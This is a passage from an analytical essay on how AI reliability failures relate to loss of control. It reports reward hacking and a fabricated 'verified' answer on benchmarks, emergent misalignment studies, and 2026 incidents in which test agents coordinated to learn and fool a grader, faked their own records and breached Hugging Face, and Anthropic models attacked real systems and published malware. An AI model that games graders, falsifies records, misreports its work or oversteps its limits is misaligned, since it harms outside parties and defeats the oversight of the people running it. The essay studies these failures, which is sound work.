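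The fall in reward hacking does not establish that the models' goals improved. Luo and colleagues do not credit better alignment, because they kept the conditions under which each model had originally run, and some models may have had easier access to the version history or the internet than others. Selection also affects the comparison, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task is then excluded. But selection explains only a small part of the change at Anthropic, since Fable 5 had cheated on 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. A result of none out of 96 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

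In one case from the same study, the two failures are hard to tell apart. An agent fetched a web page and received only its opening words. It then claimed that the article listed an artwork at number 17, added a gallery number it had no evidence for, and said it had verified everything. It received full credit. Luo and colleagues did not count this as reward hacking, because the record contained no evidence that the agent was aiming at a weakness in the grading. The fabrication looks more like the invented precedents in the legal brief. Someone who saw only the benchmark score couldn't tell this attempt from one in which an agent copied the answer, or from honest work.

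### Reward hacking in different settings

The question of whether hallucination and reward hacking move together only makes sense if each is a single thing with a single rate, which is doubtful for both. At one point, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. Knowing facts and admitting ignorance are different skills, and a developer can improve either without the other.

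Reward hacking varies at least as much. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes of four types in 21 text-based games and found that a model's tendency to exploit them in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Exploitation rates differed widely even among loopholes of the same type, partly because some were easier to find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such research, advises against combining different mechanisms into one rate and draws no general conclusion about whether larger models hack more.

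Other benchmarks show different trends from the rise and fall on SWE-Bench Pro. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between how well agents' programs did on tests the agents could see and on hidden tests of the same requirements. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

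In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate may depend on the task being easy enough to do honestly.

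Thaman's most useful evidence on shared causes is a comparison of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but developers refined V3 mainly by having it imitate good examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two training processes differ in other ways, and each model attempted only 40 standard tasks, so the result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference. But it suggests that much of the tendency to cheat comes from post-training. Kalai and colleagues traced invented facts to pretraining. If both accounts are right, there is little reason to expect a model's rates of cheating and invented facts to match.

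### Accuracy and consistency

Someone who defends the broad category might accept that cheating has its own trend and still expect ordinary reliability failures to improve together. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), using 15 models released over 24 months. They gave the models 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

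They measured reliability separately from accuracy. They scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Two agents can therefore both be 80% accurate and differ greatly in consistency. One might solve the same four tasks out of five every time, so a user learns which tasks to trust it with. The other might have an 80% chance on every task and would complete any given task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

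Accuracy improved much more than reliability over the two years. Overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The components also moved separately:

- **Calibration**, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably.
- **Breaches of rules**, such as changing a booking without permission, became rarer in recent models.
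- **Consistency** stayed low, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better.
- **Robustness to rewording** varied a great deal between models, with modest gains among the latest.
- **Robustness to technical faults** was already near its maximum in most models, at least for the faults in the test.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because developers were training for them, although they can't confirm this from outside the companies. Targeted training would also fit the sudden drop in reward hacking. If so, failures decline when developers work on them, and progress on one carries over to others less than people would expect of failures grouped in the same risk category.

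Their study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and relies on a language model to judge the breaches. It doesn't cover misaligned goals, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user doesn't want. A perfect reliability score would therefore provide no evidence about misaligned goals, the most serious failure in the malfunction category.

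### Training that spreads to other behaviour

The evidence discussed so far comes from finished models, which differ in many ways at once. The best evidence for a link between failures comes from experiments that change one behaviour and look for effects on others.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known of these, by Betley and colleagues. They took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

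Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not change in this way, so further training alone did not cause the effect. Nor did models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational, so bad code alone was not enough to worsen a model's wider behaviour. The context seems to have mattered, perhaps because giving someone dangerous code without explanation suggests an assistant that doesn't mind harming its user, whereas a teacher may have good reason to show the same code. If so, the experiment links one kind of bad conduct with another, and is weaker evidence that ordinary incompetence leads to misalignment.

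A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic is closer to what developers do. As Thaman summarises it, a model that learned to hack its rewards in realistic coding exercises could also become misaligned in much broader ways, including deceptive behaviour. This broader misalignment appeared in some of the evaluations, and certain precautions reduced it. Taylor and colleagues found that low-stakes reward hacks also led models to cheat in new settings and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ones. The experiment by Qi and colleagues with 80 exploitable tasks is consistent with these findings.

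Someone who fixes a faulty grading program to get better software may therefore also be preventing a worse failure. This is an argument for having the same people think about both kinds of failure.

These experiments show only that training can make several kinds of misbehaviour worse together. They don't show that reducing an everyday failure makes a model better behaved in general, and none tested whether teaching a model to admit ignorance made it cheat less. The researchers also set out to produce the effect, so the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs in products. If the effect were strong and unavoidable, the models that cheated on around 70% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks should have been badly misaligned in most other respects, but Luo and colleagues did not check whether they were.

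### Systematic and inconsistent error

Failures can also be compared by their form. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether advanced systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no purpose. Most of the work came from a research fellowship at Anthropic.

They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

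error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. (Statisticians use "bias" for consistent error of any kind, not only error that favours some groups.) Error-incoherence is the inconsistent part's share of the total:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose an office repeatedly asks four AI agents to order 100 boxes of paper. The second, third and fourth agents each alternate between two amounts.

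| Agent | Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90 or 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 104 or 112 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 0.2 |
| D | 98 or 106 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |

Agents A and B have equally large errors, but A's are entirely systematic and B's entirely inconsistent. Agent C orders 108 boxes on average, which is 8 too many, so its bias² is 64. Each of its orders is 4 boxes from that average, so its variance is 16. Agent D's orders are equally scattered, so its variance is also 16, but its bias is much smaller. Its total error is only a quarter of C's, yet its error-incoherence is four times as high.

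Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions designed to reveal worrying attitudes. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The clearest result is that inconsistency accounted for a larger share of models' errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more inconsistent, though about as accurate.

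Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

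### Disputes over the measure

The paper drew quick criticism. In the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a ratio doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Agents C and D illustrate this. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were about as coherent as smaller models' or more so, and that none of the results support predictions about superintelligent systems.

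Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior researchers, replied that the results are mixed and hard to summarise, but that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent. He apologised for sloppy wording in an accompanying blog post and revised it. He defended the ratio on the grounds that the paper is about what failures look like, not how often they occur. He also prefers to extrapolate from measured trends rather than from thought experiments, because trends in small models have often held for much larger ones.

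RobertM is right that "incoherence" is a poor word choice, since in ordinary English it suggests a confused system. A reply from the paper's side conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that even the inconsistent part may combine failures with different causes. Sohl-Dickstein has the better argument about the composition of errors, which matters for safety even if the total is falling. But his measure would miss a system that behaves well in tests and pursues its own goals later. He maintains that such a system would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an unwanted outcome, which is true only if someone measures the outcome when the system is no longer hiding it.

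The finding about length has a problem too, because the correlation is probably real but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the available answers, whereas a long chain can be made to support almost any. Long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

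### Industrial accidents and wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues think their results make it more likely that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The comparison makes sense for inconsistent errors because they don't build on each other or interfere with the engineer who corrects them. Independent checks are also very effective against them. If three checks each miss a fault 10% of the time, at random, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But three copies of a model that share a systematic fault may all miss the same error. A system that consistently pursues a wrong goal can also take many small steps in the same direction, and it may work around a check that blocks its way. Factories and power plants rarely face this problem, so their safety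 record would be a poor guide to it.

Putting everyday failures and loss of control in the same risk category looks more reasonable if advanced systems mostly fail inconsistently. The most serious failures would then be larger versions of the errors that Rabanser and colleagues measured, and preventing them would mean making systems more reliable. They could still be terrible, as the false alarm of 1983 might have been. False citations and uncontrollable systems have much less in common if advanced systems mostly fail systematically.

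But a systematic error doesn't require a goal. The health tool had no goal, yet its racial bias was almost entirely systematic. Small models in the curve experiment made large systematic errors because they lacked ability. Error-incoherence therefore can't distinguish the failures at the two ends of the malfunction category, since a consistently wrong calculator and a consistently disobedient agent could get the same score.

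The prediction about accidents also assumes that developers reward the right thing. Hägele and colleagues point out that greater capability should reduce a model's departures from its training objective, but not the gap between that objective and what people wanted. If the objective were badly chosen, systematic error would eventually dominate. They believe their tasks had no serious fault of this type, but benchmarks that reward guesses and graders that accept copied answers certainly do. Hägele and colleagues therefore conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important, which makes their paper a weaker argument against misaligned goals than its headline suggests.

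### What the trends leave open

The diverging trends and the spreading misbehaviour are compatible, because a flawed reward may contribute to several failures while developers can suppress each one in a different way. In that case, the shared cause is a reason to study the failures together, but a company can't use better scores on one as evidence of progress on another. For example, a customer who hears that a new model hardly ever cheats can infer very little about how often it will invent court cases.

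None of these studies observed loss of control. The agents that copied answers did so in tests that people had set up and could stop, and the broadly misaligned models showed that behavior during evaluations. Rates of cheating or hallucination also don't measure whether a model has the capability and opportunity that loss of control would require.

Existing trends can't be extended to estimate how likely loss of control is. Confirmed reward hacking by OpenAI's models went from 2% to 68% and then to none within a few releases, so a forecast extrapolated from the first two results would have been badly wrong about the third. Even if the rate declined steadily, a later model may misbehave much less often than an earlier one and still be able to do far more damage when it does.

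## Capable agents that exceed their instructions without seeking power

The overreaching agent is the hardest of the five test cases to classify. It does its task well but breaks a limit in the process, and it doesn't resist when someone stops it. Earlier real examples were mostly small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that systems that exploit flaws in their reward functions have typically behaved in unintended but benign ways. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and there is little sign that the agents were seeking lasting power.

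### Reckless misalignment

Reckless misalignment occurs when a capable system disregards limits or side effects while pursuing a task. It can cause serious harm even though the system isn't trying to gain power. A courier is reckless in this sense if he drives across a school playground to deliver a parcel on time, with no wish to harm the children or gain power.

Capable agents that exceed their instructions without seeking power are a less familiar threat model than an AI takeover, and writers who discuss similar cases categorize them differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) defines a threat model as a description of the source of a possible harm that helps people choose measures against it. It separates harms of incompetence from harms of misdirected competence. A reckless agent belongs in the second category with systems that might take over, rather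 than in the first with an image classifier that mislabels pictures.

In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Anca Dragan lists four threat models: misuse, systemic risks, accidents and "optimized misalignment". Her example of an accident is an AI with power over consequential decisions that unintentionally causes a bad outcome. A reckless agent doesn't fit neatly into either accidents or optimized misalignment, because it breaks the rule deliberately but harm isn't its goal.

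The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company knows its models can often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". No court has yet tested the allegations.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to attack a target program through one specified weakness. Some of the agents instead attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

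Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters were switched off for the test.

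The trouble began because an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets could not be attacked through the specified weakness, and the instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by other means. But they expected a grader to read the record of each attempt and disqualify them, so they set out to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it.

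On this basis, the investigators reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the grader, not at stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader. It was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because language-model agents did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack.

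The agents were also wrong about the grader. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read the records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. This ordinary factual error helped turn an attempt to cheat on a test into an attack on another company. The agents were both highly capable and badly mistaken, so neither "competence failure" nor "goal failure" alone fully describes what happened.

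The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. Agents had also gained access to a test environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider.

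Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. A few of these wrote in their reasoning that their access had stopped working and that they would wait. But agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the investigators did not examine, continued after that date.

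### Power as a means

These agents may have had some interest in power. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and some agents obtained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. Some also ran experiments because the results might be useful to other agents, even though this was likely to ruin their chances on their own tasks, which suggests that they cared about more than the tasks they were assigned.

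The agents seem to have treated access as a means of passing the test, though someone worried about takeovers could reasonably see the early stages of one here, since gaining access and allies is useful for almost any goal. One of the main organisers of the wider cheating effort lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack revealed no connection to the test targets. Another agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, but carried on with the rest of the attack.

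More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the main attack on Hugging Face joined in, even though agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. The agents worked hard to mislead the automated grader, including by faking entries in their own records, but in their reasoning they seldom mentioned hiding anything from people.

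None of this shows what the agents would have done if a more harmful act had looked useful. The investigation did not cover that question. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

### Three breaches by Anthropic's models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all. The task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the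 tests.

Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

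Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software where anyone could download it. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing the software would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026, and never reconsidered.

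An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The software registry's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. No one else outside the tests seems to have noticed. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

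Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Mythos 5 did harm during a test because it wrongly concluded that the real systems it reached were part of the simulation. Researchers usually worry about the opposite effect of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. They fear that a model will behave well because it knows it's in a test.

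### The incidents under the International Report's definitions

California's complaint includes another case. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly left its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

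| Incident | Did the system function as intended? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at Hugging Face | No, they broke an explicit rule about method | Many runs ended suddenly, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Opus 4.7 | No, although it pursued its assigned goal | Its runs finished, and Anthropic found the breach later |
| Mythos 5 | No, although it pursued its assigned goal | The registry removed the software |
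| Anthropic's research model | No, until it stopped | The model stopped itself |
| OpenAI's agent in September | No, according to California | People stopped the run |

Every incident is a reliability failure under the International Report's broad 2026 definition, because none of the systems did what its developer intended. The narrower, ordinary meaning fits badly, because an unreliable product usually performs poorly or erratically, and these agents did neither. When more than nine in ten agents join an attack, their behaviour is extremely consistent.

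None of the incidents was loss of control as the International Report defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. But "regaining control" implies that someone noticed the problem and acted, which is only partly true here. California says that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. By then the attack had shrunk, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with anyone's decision. An incident's classification therefore depends partly on how it ends, which nobody can know while it is under way. This is a practical reason to treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

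### Competing labels

People involved in the incidents described them in terms that assign responsibility differently.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and described the agents' actions as dangerous and undirected by any human. After the lawsuit, a company spokesperson referred to "misaligned model activity", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators also considered the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

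Anthropic said its own incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software through which a model acts. Anthropic's description is reasonable for the research model, which got its false belief from its instructions and stopped when it realised the belief was wrong. The description is too generous to Opus 4.7, which recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking them. Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of good behaviour, regardless of what it believed.

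State officials have blamed OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of state attorneys general attributed what it called an AI security breach to missing safeguards. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Krueger similarly complains that the word "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

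But California also calls these events "loss-of-control incidents", and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. The state uses the term for something much milder than the International Report does. Its figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, let alone 80 systems that nobody could bring back under control. A reader of both documents who missed this difference might conclude that the report's most extreme scenario has already happened dozens of times.

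*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the models' "malfunction" to misconfigured test environments. An AI system wrote this explanation, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view. "Malfunction" is an odd word for it, because the misconfiguration was in the environments and the models had no broken part. *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, classes the Hugging Face attack as reward hacking. That label fits the agents' apparent motive well but explains less about why they were willing to damage an outsider, since a model can cheat on a test without harming anyone.

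### Whether current systems still lack the capabilities

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They had no evidence like the July attack, which is relevant to several of those capabilities.

The agents sustained a complicated operation over several days, divided the work among hundreds of participants and recovered from setbacks. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Assessing one system alone may therefore underestimate what many copies can do together. The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, though the investigators found only small tests of this.

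The agents lacked other abilities, or at least did not show them. They ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues do not report that any of them kept running elsewhere on its own, and Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. To escape human control permanently, a system would have to survive determined attempts to shut it down, and these agents mostly faced no such attempt. Their success partly reflects OpenAI's weak monitoring, so it does not show what the models could do against a careful opponent.

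Bengio and colleagues also required a tendency to use such abilities against oversight. The agents worked against automated checks, but that isn't the same as having a settled plan to escape human control. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* accepted that current systems have real faults but thought it very unlikely that they were scheming against their developers.

Experts disagree about the risks of newer models. Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 4 models were highly unlikely to cause severe harm. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research argued that the company's safety reports don't demonstrate a low risk of loss of control. They may be right, but that wouldn't be evidence that the risk is high.

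The February finding should probably be narrower now. It is still plausible that no current system could keep control if people tried hard to take it back. But agents have shown some of the most important relevant capabilities in an attack on a real company, so it is no longer safe to say that current systems lack these capabilities altogether.

### Negligence, recklessness and purpose

Criminal law has terms for harm that a person did not intend but is still to blame for. Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures, defines four levels of culpability. People are negligent if they fail to notice a serious and unjustified risk that they should have noticed, and reckless if they notice such a risk and go ahead anyway. They act knowingly if they are practically certain of the result, and purposely if they are trying to bring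 it about.

One objection is that these grades describe states of mind. Calling an agent reckless seems to require that it was aware of a risk and chose to ignore it, and nobody knows whether a language model is aware of anything. The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle this, since it may not reflect what produced their behaviour.

But evaluators can grade the behaviour without settling the question. They can rerun a scenario and change what the system is told, which can reveal what it was trying to do, much as correcting the apple-buying assistant does.

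| Grade | Behaviour in repeated tests | Closest incident |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It misses or misreads warning signs, but stops when told plainly that the target is real | Anthropic's research model |
| Recklessness | It continues after clear information that it may harm outsiders | Opus 4.7 |
| Knowledge | It continues when the harm is practically certain | No clear case |
| Purpose | It causes the harm even when a harmless method would work just as well | No clear case |

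One run of each model isn't enough to establish its grade, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Mythos 5 is hard to grade because it identified the danger and then found reasons to dismiss it. A person who reached the same conclusion sincerely but carelessly would usually count as negligent, while one who was looking for an excuse not to know might be judged more harshly. Telling the model plainly that the internet was real, and seeing whether it still published the software, would help show which description fits.

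The code also applies its grades to each element of an offence separately, which helps classify the Hugging Face attack. The agents deliberately entered systems that they had described as out of bounds, so the unauthorised access looks knowing or purposeful. But they seem to have disregarded the damage they might do to Hugging Face, rather than intended it. "Reckless" therefore describes their attitude to harm better than their attitude to the rule, and a single label for the whole incident would hide that difference.

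An agent can exceed its limits without being reckless. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a shopping agent may inadvertently exceed its authority because it doesn't understand the consequences of its actions. Stating its limits more clearly might be enough to correct that agent. But the agents at Hugging Face already had a clear rule about method and put enormous effort into getting around it, so they would need limits they could not override.

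Blaming the agent also risks distracting people from its makers. The same grades apply more naturally to the people who build and test AI systems, who certainly have states of mind. California alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That charge would depend on what people at the company knew, regardless of the agents' written reasoning.

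## Differences in remedy

Clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that misunderstands its limits, but not for one that works around them. Critics of the malfunction category can build a general argument on this contrast:

1. Developers can measure reliability failures by testing, and reduce them by ordinary engineering.
2. A misaligned system may behave differently when someone tests it.
3. The same remedy therefore can't serve both.

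If this is right, a large programme of testing for "malfunctions" might reveal a lot about false citations and almost nothing about loss of control. Both premises are mostly true, but the conclusion is too strong, because some remedies work even when no one knows which kind of failure to expect.

### Mistakes without an adversary

A Google DeepMind paper supports the first premise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by what would prevent them, so it separates mistakes from misalignment. In a mistake, a system does harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid may overload a transmission line and cause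 a blackout because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

Nobody in this example is trying to burn out the line. Shah and colleagues argue that when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering can reduce the risk drastically, and should work about as well on AI mistakes as it does on human ones. They suggest four measures:

- Make the system more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
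- Keep it away from decisions with extreme stakes. The leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- Use a shield, which is a separate check that each action is safe before the system carries it out. An AI system that cooled data centres had a check of this kind to keep it within safe operating limits.
- Deploy in stages, starting where little can go wrong, as developers of self-driving cars do.

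They left mistakes out of the rest of their plan because they thought mistakes were much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. They weren't dismissing everyday failures, because by "severe" they meant bad enough to significantly harm humanity, and a fatal crash of a self-driving car doesn't qualify. They also named two exceptions. An AI scientist might invent something terrible without realising it, and armed forces under pressure from rivals might deploy a system despite the risks. The false alarm of 1983 resembles the second exception.

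The comparison with human mistakes is a little optimistic. Bengio and colleagues note that AI failures can happen on a larger scale than human ones and are harder to predict, and that users who trust a confident answer often miss them. A thousand copies of one model could overload a thousand lines at once, where a tired engineer would overload only one. These differences make AI mistakes harder to contain, but they don't defeat the argument, because safety engineers have long dealt with faults that several components share.

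Everyday failures can involve an adversary too. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider looks for an input that will make the agent fail, even though the agent has no bad goal of its own. A low average failure rate gives little protection against a person who can keep trying until something works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) mentions a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. The presence of an adversary therefore doesn't neatly separate "loss of control" from "reliability" problems.

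### What clean tests can show

Where nobody is searching for weaknesses, testing can put a number on reliability. Suppose a system fails at some unknown rate *p*, and engineers run *n* independent tests. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

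Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, engineers can be 95% confident that a system's true failure rate is below 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. If the rate were higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.1%.

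Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the use. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still make up to 1,000 mistakes a day. To support a failure rate below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A person who spent a minute checking each result would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software can check results much faster, but it also makes errors, and a checker that misses half of all failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate.

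A single failure also sets the testing back. If engineers find a fault on the 2,999th test and repair it, their earlier results come from a system that no longer exists. They may have good reason to think the repair changed nothing else, but it's hard to be sure of that with a trained model.

The first premise is sound for moderate failure rates and gets weaker as the required rate falls. Even then, testing is valuable because engineers can use it to estimate how much they don't know. But besides independence, the rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

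### When tests don't resemble use

Ordinary systems often break the first assumption. Suppose that 1% of the photographs given in use to the classifier that learned to recognise ripe tomatoes under white lamps are taken in evening light, and that it mislabels half of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.5%. But if the engineers took all their test photographs under the lamps, they could easily get 3,000 correct results in a row and conclude that the rate was below 0.1%. More tests under the same lamps would make them more confident in that wrong conclusion.

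Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can list everything people will ask them. Leading models can pass medical exams, yet in one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only after release. Casper and Mindermann give the example of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how far the model would go to agree with users, and it affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

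This is a serious objection to sharply distinguishing failures that testing can measure from those it can't. When a developer says that hallucination is under control because a benchmark score has improved, the claim is weaker than it sounds. But the straightforward response is to keep collecting tests from real use. The classifier doesn't work any better when an engineer is watching, so someone who samples its labels will find the fault about as often as it occurs.

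### When a system recognises a test

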